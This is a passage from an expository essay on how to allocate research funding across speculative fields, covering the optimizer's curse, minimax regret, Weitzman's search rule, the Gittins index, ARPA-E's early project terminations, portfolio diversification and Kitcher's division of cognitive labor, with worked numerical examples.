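The model so far treats each field as one large problem, but most fields contain many. Cotton-Barratt argues that returns should still be roughly logarithmic if the problems vary widely in difficulty and the harder ones are no more valuable than the easier ones. Imagine a field with ten problems that cost £1 million each to solve, ten that cost £10 million each and ten that cost £100 million each. Solving the cheapest group costs £10 million, the next £100 million and the last £1 billion. Each group costs ten times as much as the one before but brings the same benefit if the solutions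 are equally valuable.

How quickly the marginal value of spending falls depends somewhat on the order in which scientists solve the problems. They would start with the problems that offered the most benefit per pound if they knew every cost and benefit, but might work on all of them at once if they knew nothing. Cotton-Barratt modelled the second case in a spreadsheet, with 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. As spending rose from 1,000 to 2,000 units, the marginal value fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with 2 under logarithmic returns, because the remaining resources were concentrated on fewer and fewer unsolved problems. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He doubts that this concentration is common in practice, since research usually raises new questions as it answers old ones.

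*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) draws its evidence from drug approvals, historical progress in research, and experience curves, which show how costs fall as an industry produces more. But these areas have long records of success, so they are weak evidence about fields that have produced nothing yet.

The argument for whole fields also assumes that no single discovery is worth far more than the rest. Yet Scherer and Harhoff found that a tenth of innovations often produce most of the returns. In such a field, the actual benefits arrive in jumps. For these fields, Cotton-Barratt recommends going back to the single-problem model, in which the logarithmic curve describes only the benefits a funder should expect beforehand.

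Sometimes the funder also knows too much for the model to apply. If a project includes 1,000 units of routine work, it can't succeed for less. If a slow method is certain to work, as one was for the Human Genome Project, the probabilities should have a spike at that method's cost.

One alternative is to assume that difficulty follows a Pareto distribution, which has a long tail of very hard problems. The chance of success from the next unit is then α/z, where α describes how thin the tail is. Neglectedness matters in the same way as before. But this version assumes every problem is solvable, and α is harder to estimate than an upper limit on the cost.

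Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that other funders don't react. A grant may attract more money by showing that a field is promising, or it may lead other funders to withdraw because somebody else is now paying. Cotton-Barratt had no data on which effect is more common.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if each field's estimate is right on average, the field chosen for having the highest estimate will on average be worth less than estimated, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that was too optimistic. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

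Suppose three fields are equally valuable, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will be about 0.85 too high on average. With 30 fields, it will be about 2 too high, according to a textbook passage quoted in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

The effect is weaker when the true values are further apart. When three options are spaced one standard deviation of the error apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, and the funder picks the best one 73% of the time. With gaps of two standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.21. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures as a correction, because a mistake in their original simulation had produced disappointments of only 0.22 and 0.05.

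The problem is worse for speculative fields because their estimates are noisier. In *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger titotal simulated a choice among 30 charities. Half were "grounded" and half "speculative", with the same distribution of true effects, but the errors in the speculative estimates were four times as large. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time, and choosing it was usually a mistake. Ignoring the speculative charities would have saved nearly twice as many lives.

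Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate toward what the funder would have expected before the analysis. If V is the estimate and μ is the prior expectation, the revised estimate is

αV + (1 − α)μ, where α = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²).

In titotal's simulation, the true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives per million dollars. The estimation errors had a standard deviation of 50 for grounded charities and 200 for speculative ones, so the weight on the estimate, α, was 0.8 for grounded charities and 0.2 for speculative ones. With a prior expectation of zero, an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200 for a grounded charity and 50 for a speculative one. After this correction, the evaluator picked a grounded charity 90% of the time and made the right choice between the two leading candidates about 75% of the time.

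The same correction would lower the $22 estimate for fusion to $6 if the average field returned $2 per dollar and α were 0.2.

How much to discount a speculative field depends on how much the true values of such fields vary, as well as on the size of the errors. If speculative fields had errors four times as large as ordinary ones, but their true values also varied four times as much, α would be the same for both. The true values of speculative fields may well vary that much, since a few fields could turn out to be hugely valuable. Funders never observe the true values, though, only estimates that mix real differences with errors.

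Fields can also share errors. If one mistaken assumption leads a funder to overestimate every field, the ranking may still be right, and a correction that treats the errors as independent will go too far. GiveWell avoids a general correction for reasons like these, but it does discount particular estimates. It multiplies the estimated benefit of deworming by 0.13, since the evidence for higher incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups to a single experiment. Titotal doubts that this is enough, because GiveWell may still treat two estimates as equally reliable when one is much noisier.

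The best correction also depends on the funder's purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes choosing the best option from accurately estimating the chosen option's value. If all fields have equally noisy estimates and the same prior expectation, shrinking the estimates keeps the funder from promising too much but doesn't change the fields' order. Shrinking can change which field the funder chooses when some estimates are noisier than others, as they usually are when speculative fields compete with established ones.

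### Choosing without probabilities

Some funders may think any numbers for p and B would be made up. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) objects to the "incredible certitude" of policy analysis that makes exact predictions from weak evidence. He would rather report the range of outcomes the evidence allows, then choose a policy using that range.

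Suppose a funder has 100 units to divide between two fields. A safe field produces 1 unit of benefit for each unit of money. A speculative field produces somewhere between 0 and 4, and the funder has no idea where in that range. To keep things simple, neither field has diminishing returns. The funder could follow any of these rules:

| Rule | Share for the speculative field | Benefit if it returns 0 | Benefit if it returns 4 | Largest regret |
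|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | 0% | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| Expected value with a uniform prior | 100% | 0 | 400 | 100 |
| Minimax regret | 75% | 25 | 325 | 75 |

*Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case. The speculative field might return nothing, so the funder puts everything in the safe field. Because this rule ignores everything except the worst case, the funder would still refuse the speculative field if it could return 4,000 instead of 4. In a related problem, Manski's *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) shows that a maximin planner keeps the existing policy, whatever the evidence for the new one. A funder who followed maximin would support hardly any speculative research.

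The funder could instead treat every return between 0 and 4 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. The speculative field then has an expected return of 2, so it gets all the money. But the funder could represent the same ignorance by spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.04 to 4, as Cotton-Barratt does for difficulty. The expected return would then be about 0.86 and the safe field would get all the money, so the choice of prior reverses the decision.

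### Minimax regret

Regret is the difference between what the funder gets and what the best choice in hindsight would have produced. *Minimax regret* means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

Let s be the share of the budget that goes to the speculative field. If that field returns 4, each unit put in the safe field would have returned 3 more in the speculative one, so the regret is 300(1 − s). If it returns 0, every unit put in the speculative field was wasted, and the regret is 100s. Raising s reduces the first regret and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. This happens at s = 0.75, when both are 75. At that share, any return between 0 and 4 produces less regret.

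Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, gives the general result. If the known option is worth W and the uncertain one is worth between L and U, with W somewhere in between, the uncertain option should get a share of

(U − W) / (U − L).

Here that is (4 − 1)/(4 − 0), or 75%. The formula always recommends a split when the better option is uncertain. By contrast, a funder who maximises expected value will almost never split the money in this example, since a split is only as good as the best option if the two expected returns are exactly equal. (In the earlier 100-unit example, expected value did favour a split, but only because each field had diminishing returns.)

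If the funder can't split the money, minimax regret favours the speculative field, because the largest possible regret from choosing it is 100, compared with 300 from not choosing it. The funder would make the same choice by assuming that the field will return 2, the midpoint of its range.

Manski illustrates the case for diversification with an imaginary disease called x-pox, which kills everyone who goes untreated. Doctors know that one of two treatments works, but not which, and taking both is fatal. If a health agency gives everybody the same treatment, either everyone lives or everyone dies. If it gives each treatment to half the population, exactly half will survive. The expected number of survivors is the same under both policies if each treatment is equally likely to work, and Manski accepts that one could reasonably argue for either policy.

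The case for splitting is stronger if the results can guide later decisions. Manski imagines a school district where pupils complete an average of 2.7 years of high school. A new summer programme might bring the average anywhere from 0 to 4 years, so the district initially gives it to (4 − 2.7)/4, or 32.5%, of pupils. A year later, 90% of them have completed their first year, so the average must lie between 0.9 and 3.9, and the share rises to 40%, then to 50% and 70% as more results come in, and to 100% when the programme proves better. Research funders could update their shares in the same way, but they might have to wait decades for comparable results.

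The main weakness of minimax regret is that the extreme cases determine the answer. If the best possible return were 10 instead of 4, the speculative field would get 90% of the money, and at 100 it would get 99%. These best cases may be wildly unlikely, but the rule ignores their probability. A field's supporters therefore have a strong incentive to exaggerate what it might achieve.

Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, show that this is a general problem. Even if a planner considers hundreds of scenarios, only a few usually determine the decision. When the planner is choosing a single amount, such as s, two scenarios are enough. They argue that planners who use minimax rules to avoid arbitrary probabilities often rely instead on an equally arbitrary choice of scenarios.

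They also point out that adding an option can change the decision even if nobody chooses it. Suppose the funder must put all 100 units in one field, and the speculative field will return either 0 or 4 per unit. Minimax regret favours the speculative field, as before. Now add a rival field that returns 3.5 per unit if the speculative field fails and 0 if it succeeds. The largest possible regret rises to 350 for the speculative field, stays at 300 for the safe field, and is 400 for the rival, so the funder switches to the safe field. Supporters of the safe field could exploit this by getting the rival onto the list.

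Still, minimax regret tends to do better than guarding against the worst outcome. Anderson and Zachary compared the two rules on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing each cost at random between 0 and 1. Minimising the worst cost led to an average cost of 0.343, and minimising the largest regret to 0.329. A planner who knew the scenarios were equally likely could have achieved 0.325, so ignoring the probabilities raised the minimax-regret planner's average cost by only 0.004. These problems had no extreme payoffs, though, and the rule could do much worse with a field that has a very small chance of an enormous payoff.

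### Using partial beliefs

Many funders can rule out some probabilities but can't settle on a single set. They may be confident that a field's chance of success is above 10% but unable to say whether it is 20% or 60%. Manski's *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) mentions a rule for this case that economists call *maxmin expected utility*. The funder calculates each option's expected value under every set of probabilities it finds credible, and picks the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

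Suppose the speculative field returns 4 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and experts estimate its chance of success at between 20% and 60%. Its expected return is then between 0.8 and 2.4. The lowest value is less than 1, so the safe field gets all the money. If the most pessimistic expert said 30% instead, the lowest value would be 1.2, and the speculative field would get all the money. A funder who accepts every probability from 0 to 100% is using maximin, and one who accepts only a single estimate is maximising expected value.

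A funder can use partial knowledge without assigning exact probabilities. Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners state only that some scenarios are more likely than others, for example that an extreme scenario is less likely than a central one. In the earlier example, if the funder knew only that success was at least as likely as failure, it could conclude that the speculative field's expected return was at least 2.

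The main objection is that the decision depends only on the most pessimistic credible estimate. If nine experts gave the speculative field a 90% chance of success and one gave it 20%, the money would go to the safe field. Experts disagree most about speculative fields, so a funder using this rule would often reject them because of a single pessimist.

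## Which field should be tried first, and when should it be dropped?

The methods so far divide the whole budget at once. A funder who can investigate one option at a time may do better, because an early success can make later investigations unnecessary and an early failure frees money for something else. But the funder then has to decide what to try first and when to stop.

### Weitzman's search problem

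In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman imagined a searcher called Pandora who faces several closed boxes, each with an unknown reward inside. She knows how likely each possible reward is, but opening a box costs money and may take time. She can stop at any time and keeps only the best reward she has found.

In his example, an organisation wants a cheaper way to make some product. It can research two technologies, alpha and omega, but would use only the better one.

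| | Alpha | Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of research | 15 | 20 |
| Time needed | 1 period | 2 periods |
| Possible savings | 100 or 55, equally likely | 240 (20% chance) or 0 (80%) |

The interest rate is 10% per period, so the organisation divides a saving one period away by 1.1 and a saving two periods away by 1.21. Researching only alpha is worth −15 + 77.5/1.1 = 55.5. Researching only omega is worth −20 + 48/1.21 = 19.7. Alpha is also cheaper and quicker to research and has a better worst case, so most people would start with it.

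Suppose the organisation starts with alpha. If alpha saves 100, the organisation should stop, because going on to omega would be worth only −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 100)/1.21 = 85.8. If alpha saves 55, going on is worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55)/1.21 = 56.0, which is slightly better than stopping. The whole plan is therefore worth −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 56.0)/1.1 = 55.9.

If the organisation starts with omega, it has a 20% chance of saving 240 and stopping. Otherwise it goes on to alpha, which is worth 55.5. This plan is worth −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × 55.5)/1.21 = 56.3. Starting with omega is therefore slightly better, even though alpha is worth almost three times as much on its own.

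The reason is easier to see in the version without delays, which *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) uses as its running example. There, starting with omega is worth 78 and starting with alpha is worth 75. An organisation that starts with alpha will want to try omega whatever alpha yields, so it always pays for both. One that starts with omega finds the 240 a fifth of the time and then doesn't have to pay 15 for alpha, which saves it 3 on average.

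Weitzman's general solution uses the reservation price, the sure payoff z at which the organisation would be indifferent between taking it and paying to investigate. For alpha,

z = −15 + (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × z)/1.1,

because the organisation would fall back on z if alpha saved only 55. The solution is 55.8. For omega, z = −20 + (0.2 × 240 + 0.8 × z)/1.21, and the solution is 58.0.

Weitzman proved that Pandora should next open the box with the highest reservation price, and stop when the best reward she has found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed. Each reservation price depends only on its own box, so adding another box never changes the order of the existing ones, as it can under minimax regret.

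### Why a long shot can go first

If alpha's worse outcome were 0 instead of 55, its value on its own would fall from 55.5 to 30.5, but its reservation price would stay at 55.8. Pandora can open any box later, so the only reason to open one now is the chance of a reward high enough to end the search. How far a reward falls below that level doesn't affect the order in which she opens the boxes.

The largest possible saving strongly affects the reservation price. If omega had a 10% chance of saving 480 instead of a 20% chance of saving 240, its expected saving would be the same, but its reservation price would rise from 58.0 to 76.8.

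The formula is simple when an option either succeeds or returns nothing, and there are no delays. If success has probability p and is worth R, and the investigation costs c, then

z = (pR − c)/p = R − c/p.

Suppose two approaches to the same problem each cost £10 million. One has a 50% chance of producing £100 million of benefit, and the other has a 10% chance of producing £500 million. Both have an expected net gain of £40 million, but their reservation prices are £80 million and £400 million, so the second should be tried first.

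If every approach would produce the same benefit, the funder should start with the one that offers the highest chance of success per pound. For example, one route to a vaccine might have a 30% chance of success and cost £10 million, while another route to the same vaccine has a 50% chance and costs £25 million. Starting with the cheaper route costs £27.5 million on average, and starting with the other costs £30 million. The overall chance of getting a vaccine is 65% either way.

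This is a good argument for trying some speculative work early, but it relies on the same guesses about p and R as an expected value does. It also lets supporters of an approach move it up the order by exaggerating the payoff and lowering the probability to match, which leaves the expected value unchanged. Such a claim is hard to disprove because even a long run of failures would be consistent with it. *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025) analyses a searcher who does not know how the rewards are distributed, but allows only two possible rewards per box to keep the problem tractable.

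### Where the rule fails

Weitzman warned that his rule does not generalise easily. For example, if the organisation could research only one technology, it should choose alpha. A funder who can afford to investigate three options out of ten must work out which three to consider before using reservation prices to order them.

Weitzman's rule can fail badly when options have deadlines. In *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) construct a case with two options that each have a small chance of a large reward. Suppose each has a 1% chance of returning 100. Otherwise, the first returns 1 and the second returns nothing. They cost 0.99 and 0.9899, so their reservation prices are 1 and 1.01. If the first option is available only this year, a funder following the rule starts with the second, because its reservation price is higher, and loses the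 chance to try the first. The funder's expected net gain is about 0.01, when it could have been 1 by starting with the first.

Qin and colleagues prove that a simple alternative always achieves at least half of the best possible expected gain. The funder chooses options that it can investigate before their deadlines, fixes their order in advance, and uses a threshold to decide whether to accept each result immediately or move on.

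Weitzman's rule also assumes that Pandora opens one box at a time, but most funders award grants in rounds. In *Batched Pandora's Box* (Dughmi, Kalayci and colleagues, 2026), each round has a fixed cost. Suppose a round costs 10 and has room for two projects. Project A costs 1 and has a 10% chance of returning 100. Project B costs 1 and is certain to return 9. Neither is worth a round on its own, but funding both costs 12, including the round, and the better of their results is worth 18.1 on average.

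Now add project D, which costs 91 and is certain to return 100. The reservation prices are 90 for A, 9 for D and 8 for B, so a funder who fills the rounds in that order will pair A with D and lose 2. Dughmi and colleagues show that finding the best set of rounds is NP-hard when a round can hold three or more projects, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

Results in related fields are often correlated, so a success in one should change the funder's estimate of the others. Weitzman thought it plausible that a funder should start with the most informative option, but found no simple rule for doing so. *Optimal 4-Approximation for the Correlated Pandora's Problem* (2025) reports that later work has shown no approximation comes with any guarantee when the aim is to maximise the final reward minus costs. The 4-approximation in its title is for a different version of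 the problem, where the searcher minimises the cost of searching plus the price of the chosen option.

For a funder choosing between whole fields, the biggest problem is that Pandora keeps only one reward. If alpha were a better battery and omega a new vaccine, society would use both. Together they would be worth 75.1, and the funder would have no reason to skip alpha if omega succeeded. If the funder could afford only one, it should choose alpha.

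In *A More General Pandora Rule?*, Olszewski and Weber looked for a similar rule for cases where every reward counts, such as that of a student who benefits from each course taken while choosing a major. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, such a rule can be optimal for all costs and probabilities only if the problem can be rewritten as one of Weitzman's. His rule is therefore much more useful for choosing between rival designs for a fusion reactor than for choosing between quantum technologies and engineering biology.

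### Bandits and the Gittins index

In the *multi-armed bandit* model, every reward counts. A gambler faces several slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", with unknown average payouts and plays one at a time. Each play brings some reward and some information about that machine, so the gambler has to balance exploration against exploitation. For a funder, each machine might be a field, and each play a year of funding.

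In the 1970s the statistician John Gittins found the best strategy for a gambler who discounts later rewards at a constant rate. The gambler gives each machine a number, now called the *Gittins index*, and always plays the machine with the highest one. To calculate it, the gambler considers every possible rule for when to stop playing that machine and finds the highest value of

(expected discounted reward before stopping) / (expected discounted time before stopping).

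Suppose a new field has a 20% chance of producing 1 unit of benefit every year and an 80% chance of producing nothing, and a year of funding will show which. Each year counts 90% as much as the year before, so an endless series of years adds up to 10 discounted years. The best rule is to drop the field after one year if it fails and keep it forever if it succeeds. Under this rule, the expected discounted reward is 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the expected discounted time is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The index is the reward divided by the time, 2/2.8, or about 0.71.

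The funder should therefore try the new field before an established one that reliably produces a benefit of 0.7 a year, even though the new field's expected benefit in its first year is only 0.2. The funder loses one year's benefit from the established field if the new field fails, but the new field will produce benefits every year afterwards if it succeeds.

Beyhaghi and Cai point out that Weitzman's reservation price is a special case of the Gittins index, and a tutorial called *The Gittins Index* (2025) uses his boxes to introduce the index. The index is optimal only if the machines are independent, the gambler plays one at a time, and a machine doesn't change when nobody is playing it. Research funding fails the last two conditions, because funders support many fields at once and a field without funding loses its scientists. Funders also rarely learn much from a single year.

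### A fixed budget for exploration

Some funders pay for a few pilot studies and then commit their main budget to one field. *Budgeted Bayesian Bandits for Future Utilization* (Guha, 2026) studies this problem, in which the funder has a fixed number of tests and only the final choice counts. The Gittins index is no longer optimal in this case.

To see why, suppose the established field in the last example produces 0.75 a year, and the funder can afford one pilot study. The established field has the higher index, so a funder who follows the index tests that field, learns nothing, and ends up with 0.75. Testing the new field gives an expected benefit of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.80, because the funder can still choose the established field if the test fails. The index is calculated as if a year spent on the new field meant a year without the established field's benefits, but a pilot study doesn't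 require giving them up.

The index also doesn't account for how many tests are left. However promising a field is, it is useless to a funder with money for three pilot studies if it needs five before anyone can judge it.

In general, the time needed to compute the best strategy grows exponentially with the number of options. Guha therefore offers a method that is faster but not always optimal. The funder first makes a separate plan for each field, which sets out when to accept it and when to give up on it. The funder then ranks the plans by

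R / (q + w/T),

where R is the plan's expected payoff, q is the chance that it ends with the funder accepting the field, w is the expected number of tests, and T is the total number of tests available. The funder follows the plans in that order and stops at the first field it accepts. If the tests run out, it picks the field that looks best at that point.

This method guarantees at least 43% of the expected payoff of the best strategy, compared with a third for the best earlier method. When there are enough tests relative to the number of fields and their likely payoff, a more elaborate version comes close to guaranteeing 63%. These figures are for the worst case, so the usual result may be much better. But Guha assumes that the funder starts with correct probabilities for each field, which is doubtful for speculative research.

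Even the best strategy can often miss a valuable field when such fields are rare. Imagine 100 fields that each have a 1% chance of being valuable, and a funder who can test 50 of them. There is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 is valuable, but only a 40% chance that the funder chooses a valuable one. The 40% includes the small chance that none of the tested fields is valuable and the funder then picks a valuable one from the rest by luck.

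### Paying in stages

A funder can also stop partway through a project. Suppose a project costs 100 and has a 30% chance of producing 300. Its expected value is 90 − 100 = −10, so the funder should reject it. But if the first 20 pays for a test that shows whether the project will work, the funder can save the other 80 whenever the test fails. The project is then worth −20 + 0.3 × (300 − 80) = 46. Being able to stop adds 56, the 70% chance of failure times the 80 saved.

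A less reliable test makes the option less valuable. If half of the doomed projects pass, the funder pays the remaining 80 in 65% of cases, and the project is worth only 18. A test that every project passes would add no value.

Weitzman left staged spending out of his model, but Robert Kleinberg and colleagues later extended his rule to cover it, as Beyhaghi and Cai describe. The funder recalculates a project's reservation price after each stage and continues with whichever project has the highest. In the example with a perfect test, the reservation price starts at 153, rises to 220 if the project passes, and becomes negative if it fails. If a rival has a reservation price of 180, the funder should start with the rival. If the rival's is 100, the funder should start with this project and switch only if the test fails.

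Money already spent does not affect the decision to continue, so after a successful first stage the funder should ignore the first 20 and compare the 300 with the remaining 80. The extended rule still assumes that the funder will use only one project in the end, but being able to abandon a project is valuable even without that assumption.

Governments sometimes use this approach when they buy new technology. *Methods for Employing Real Options Models to Mitigate Risk in R&D Funding* describes competitions that begin with several funded projects and narrow them down to one.

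### How often does ARPA-E end projects early?

The US Department of Energy's Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) has funded risky energy technologies since 2009. It is one of the few public research funders that regularly reconsider projects after awarding the money. Its staff review every project each quarter, according to the National Academies' 2017 assessment, *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*. They rate a project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed major milestones and may not recover.

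Despite all this monitoring, ARPA-E ended few projects early. In Physics Today's *ARPA–E, a success by some measures, remains fragile* (2014), the agency's acting director reported that it had terminated 18 of 362 projects, or 5%. The National Academies later counted 25 of 440, or about 6%. They describe all 440 as completed, but in the same chapter they say that only 234 projects had finished by the end of 2015. If all 25 terminated projects were among those 234, the termination rate among finished projects was about 11%.

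ARPA-E staff changed projects much more often than they ended them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed, and the average project gained $200,000 and six months. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) found that the agency was more likely to expand budgets and timelines than to cut them, although projects that missed major milestones were far more likely to end early.

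The ratings suggest a reason for some patience, although the low termination rate might mean that the agency was too patient. About a third of projects rated red had improved by the next quarter, and some that stayed red for several quarters later recovered and ran to the end. Ending every project after two red quarters would have stopped these late recoveries.

Goldstein and Kearney (2020), in *Know when to fold 'em*, used the agency's internal data to study these decisions. Staff reacted more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects whose budgets or timelines they cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without cuts. This may mean that staff correctly identified the weaker projects, but a cut could also disrupt a good one, and nobody can observe what those projects would have produced without the cuts. The evidence also comes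 from a small group of connected researchers. Goldstein and Kearney were consultants to the National Academies' assessment and co-wrote a paper with Azoulay and Fuchs, who sat on the assessment's committee.

Most of these decisions concern single projects, but ARPA-E has also ended whole programmes of related projects. A programme might give $3 million each to ten teams working on the same technical challenge. The American Institute of Physics reports that the agency closed several programmes early when they could not reach their milestones. This is closer to dropping a field, though the programmes were much narrower than most budget lines and had specific targets from the start.

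Measurable targets are harder to set in basic research. One ARPA-E programme required proposals for batteries that could store energy for $100 per kilowatt-hour, so staff could check whether a team was getting closer. Azoulay and colleagues contrast this with the NIH's BRAIN Initiative, which aims to revolutionise our understanding of the human brain. They doubt that ARPA-E's approach would work there, because nobody can measure how much of the brain scientists now understand.

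The threat of termination may also discourage the exploratory work that a funder of speculative fields wants. The National Academies cite research by the economist Gustavo Manso, who argues that strict termination rules can encourage incremental improvements, but that exploration requires long time horizons and tolerance for early failure. Scientists who expect a review in three months have good reason to choose experiments that will show progress by then. A programme manager also could not have set the polymerase chain reaction as a milestone for the biologists in Yellowstone, because nobody could have foreseen that their work would lead to it.

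## Should the money be spread or concentrated?

Ending weak projects early is one way to deal with failure. Another is to fund so many projects that some succeed even if others fail. Investors protect themselves this way, and some economists think research funders should learn from them.

### The portfolio model

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed investors how to choose a *portfolio* of shares instead of judging each share separately. He described a portfolio by its expected return and its risk, meaning how widely the possible returns spread around the average. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation, whose square is the *variance*. When two shares don't rise and fall together, gains on one often offset losses on the other, so holding both reduces the risk.

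The economist Luigi Buzzacchi applied this model to grants in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding* (2022). If n projects are equally risky and their results are independent, the standard deviation of their average return is σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation for a single project. Funding two projects instead of one cuts the risk by 29%, funding five cuts it by 55%, and funding ten by 68%.

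Diversification reduces risk much less when projects tend to fail together. If every pair of projects has a correlation of 0.3, funding ten cuts the risk by only 39%, and no number of projects can cut it by more than 45%.

Buzzacchi gives an example with three projects that share a goal. Projects A and B have a correlation of 0.9 because they use almost the same method, which the experts like. Project C uses a different method that the experts rate lower, and its correlation is 0.3 with A and zero with B.

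| Projects funded | Expected return per unit of money | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| A and B | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| B and C | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| A, B and C | 0.88 | 0.20 |

A panel that ranks projects by expected return would fund A and B. A cautious funder might accept an expected return about 0.15 lower and fund B and C instead, because that reduces the standard deviation from 0.27 to 0.17.

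Portfolio thinking works against risky research here, although some writers on science funding expect it to help. The cautious funder leaves out A, which has the highest risk and the highest return of the three. Buzzacchi points out that a panel ranking proposals by expected return already ignores risk. If such panels still avoid risky projects, he blames the decision-makers' caution.

### Where the comparison with finance breaks down

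An investor can estimate the correlations between shares from years of prices. Research projects have no prices, so a funder has to guess their correlations from whether they have methods, equipment or assumptions in common. A funder also eventually runs out of good proposals, whereas an investor can buy more of a good share. Each project the funder then adds to reduce risk is likely to be worse than the last.

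A public funder also has no clear reason to give up expected benefit to reduce variance. If one agency funds B and another funds C, society gets the same protection as if a single agency had funded both. An agency may dislike variance because its next budget may depend on its results and its staff may not want to be blamed for failures, but the public gains nothing from protecting the agency's reputation.

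Standard deviation is a poor measure of risk when returns are heavy-tailed. A project with a 1% chance of returning 100, and otherwise nothing, has a standard deviation of about 10. Doubling the prize to 200 doubles the standard deviation, but the worst outcome is no worse and no more likely. A funder who disliked variance enough would reject the project with the larger prize.

Heavy tails also make diversification less effective. Buzzacchi cites simulations by Scherer and Harhoff, who found that under the most extreme distributions the average return may never stabilise as the portfolio grows, because a larger portfolio is more likely to contain a success that dwarfs all the others. Average returns were more stable under less extreme distributions, but Scherer and Harhoff still expected "at best middling success" from using diversification to stabilise returns.

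Evidence from venture capital is mixed. In a study by Buchner and colleagues that Buzzacchi describes, funds that invested in more industries had higher returns but were more likely to pick losers. Buzzacchi attributes the poor picks to less specialised managers. A research funder that spreads its money over many fields may likewise know too little about each.

### How many long shots does it take?

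A funder may care less about variance than about getting at least one big success. If each of n independent projects has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When p is 1%, that chance is 63% for 100 projects and 95% for 300. Splitting the same money into 300 grants instead of 100 helps only if the smaller grants don't reduce each project's chance too much.

The projects also have to be independent. Suppose 100 projects all rely on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being true, and each has a 10% chance of success if the assumption is true. Each project still has a 1% chance overall, and the average number of successes is still one. But the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to 10%, and adding another 200 projects of the same kind would hardly raise it.

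For a funder who doesn't mind variance, whether projects tend to succeed or fail together matters only if later successes are worth less than the first. If every success adds the same benefit, a 10% chance of about ten successes is as good as an average of one success from independent projects. But if all the projects are trying to make the same vaccine, and a second vaccine would add nothing, the independent projects are worth about six times as much.

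### Kitcher's two methods

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990) studied this kind of problem, in which scientists have several ways to reach one goal. He imagined a group of chemists who want to know the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography is more likely to work. If each chemist picks the more promising method, nobody builds models, and the group fails if crystallography fails.

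Kitcher thought that science had benefited from people who kept working on unpopular ideas. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that the forces needed to move continents were impossibly large. A few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, still kept developing the theory of continental drift.

In one version of Kitcher's model, a method used by n chemists has a chance of success of

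p(1 − e^(−kn)),

where p is its chance with unlimited effort, and k describes how quickly it responds to extra workers. For simplicity, he assumes that the two methods can't both succeed. If there are N chemists in total, the best number to assign to crystallography is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

where p₁ is the value of p for crystallography and p₂ is the value for model-building.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, p₁ is 0.6, p₂ is 0.3, and k is 0.1. Then 53 chemists should use crystallography and 47 should build models, even though crystallography is twice as promising. The chance of finding the structure is 89%, compared with 60% if everyone uses crystallography. The first few dozen crystallographers achieve nearly everything their method can, so the others are more useful building models. But if there were only seven chemists, they should all use crystallography.

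Nobody in this example dislikes variance. The chemists want only the highest chance of success, and they divide because each method has diminishing returns.

Kitcher also considered methods that make little progress until enough people are working on them. Suppose each method needs 100 chemists to reach its full potential. If there are only 100 chemists, splitting them evenly gives a 45% chance of success under his formula, compared with 60% if they all use crystallography. With 200 chemists, 100 on each method, the chance rises to 90%. So a funder who can't afford serious attempts at both methods should fund only one.

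### Can competition for credit do the spreading?

Scientists might spread out without a funder's help. Kitcher compared his high-minded chemists with a group who cared only about winning a prize for the discovery. If everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win, each chemist's chance is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so crowded methods are less attractive. In the example with 100 chemists, about two-thirds would end up using crystallography and one-third building models. The group's chance of finding the structure would be less than a percentage point below the best possible.

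In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), the philosopher Michael Strevens explains the *priority rule* as a way of directing scientists to the research programmes where they will do society the most good. Under this rule, the first scientist to make a discovery gets the credit, and rivals get none, however close they were. If a second discovery of the same thing adds almost nothing, rewarding it would encourage too many people to pursue it.

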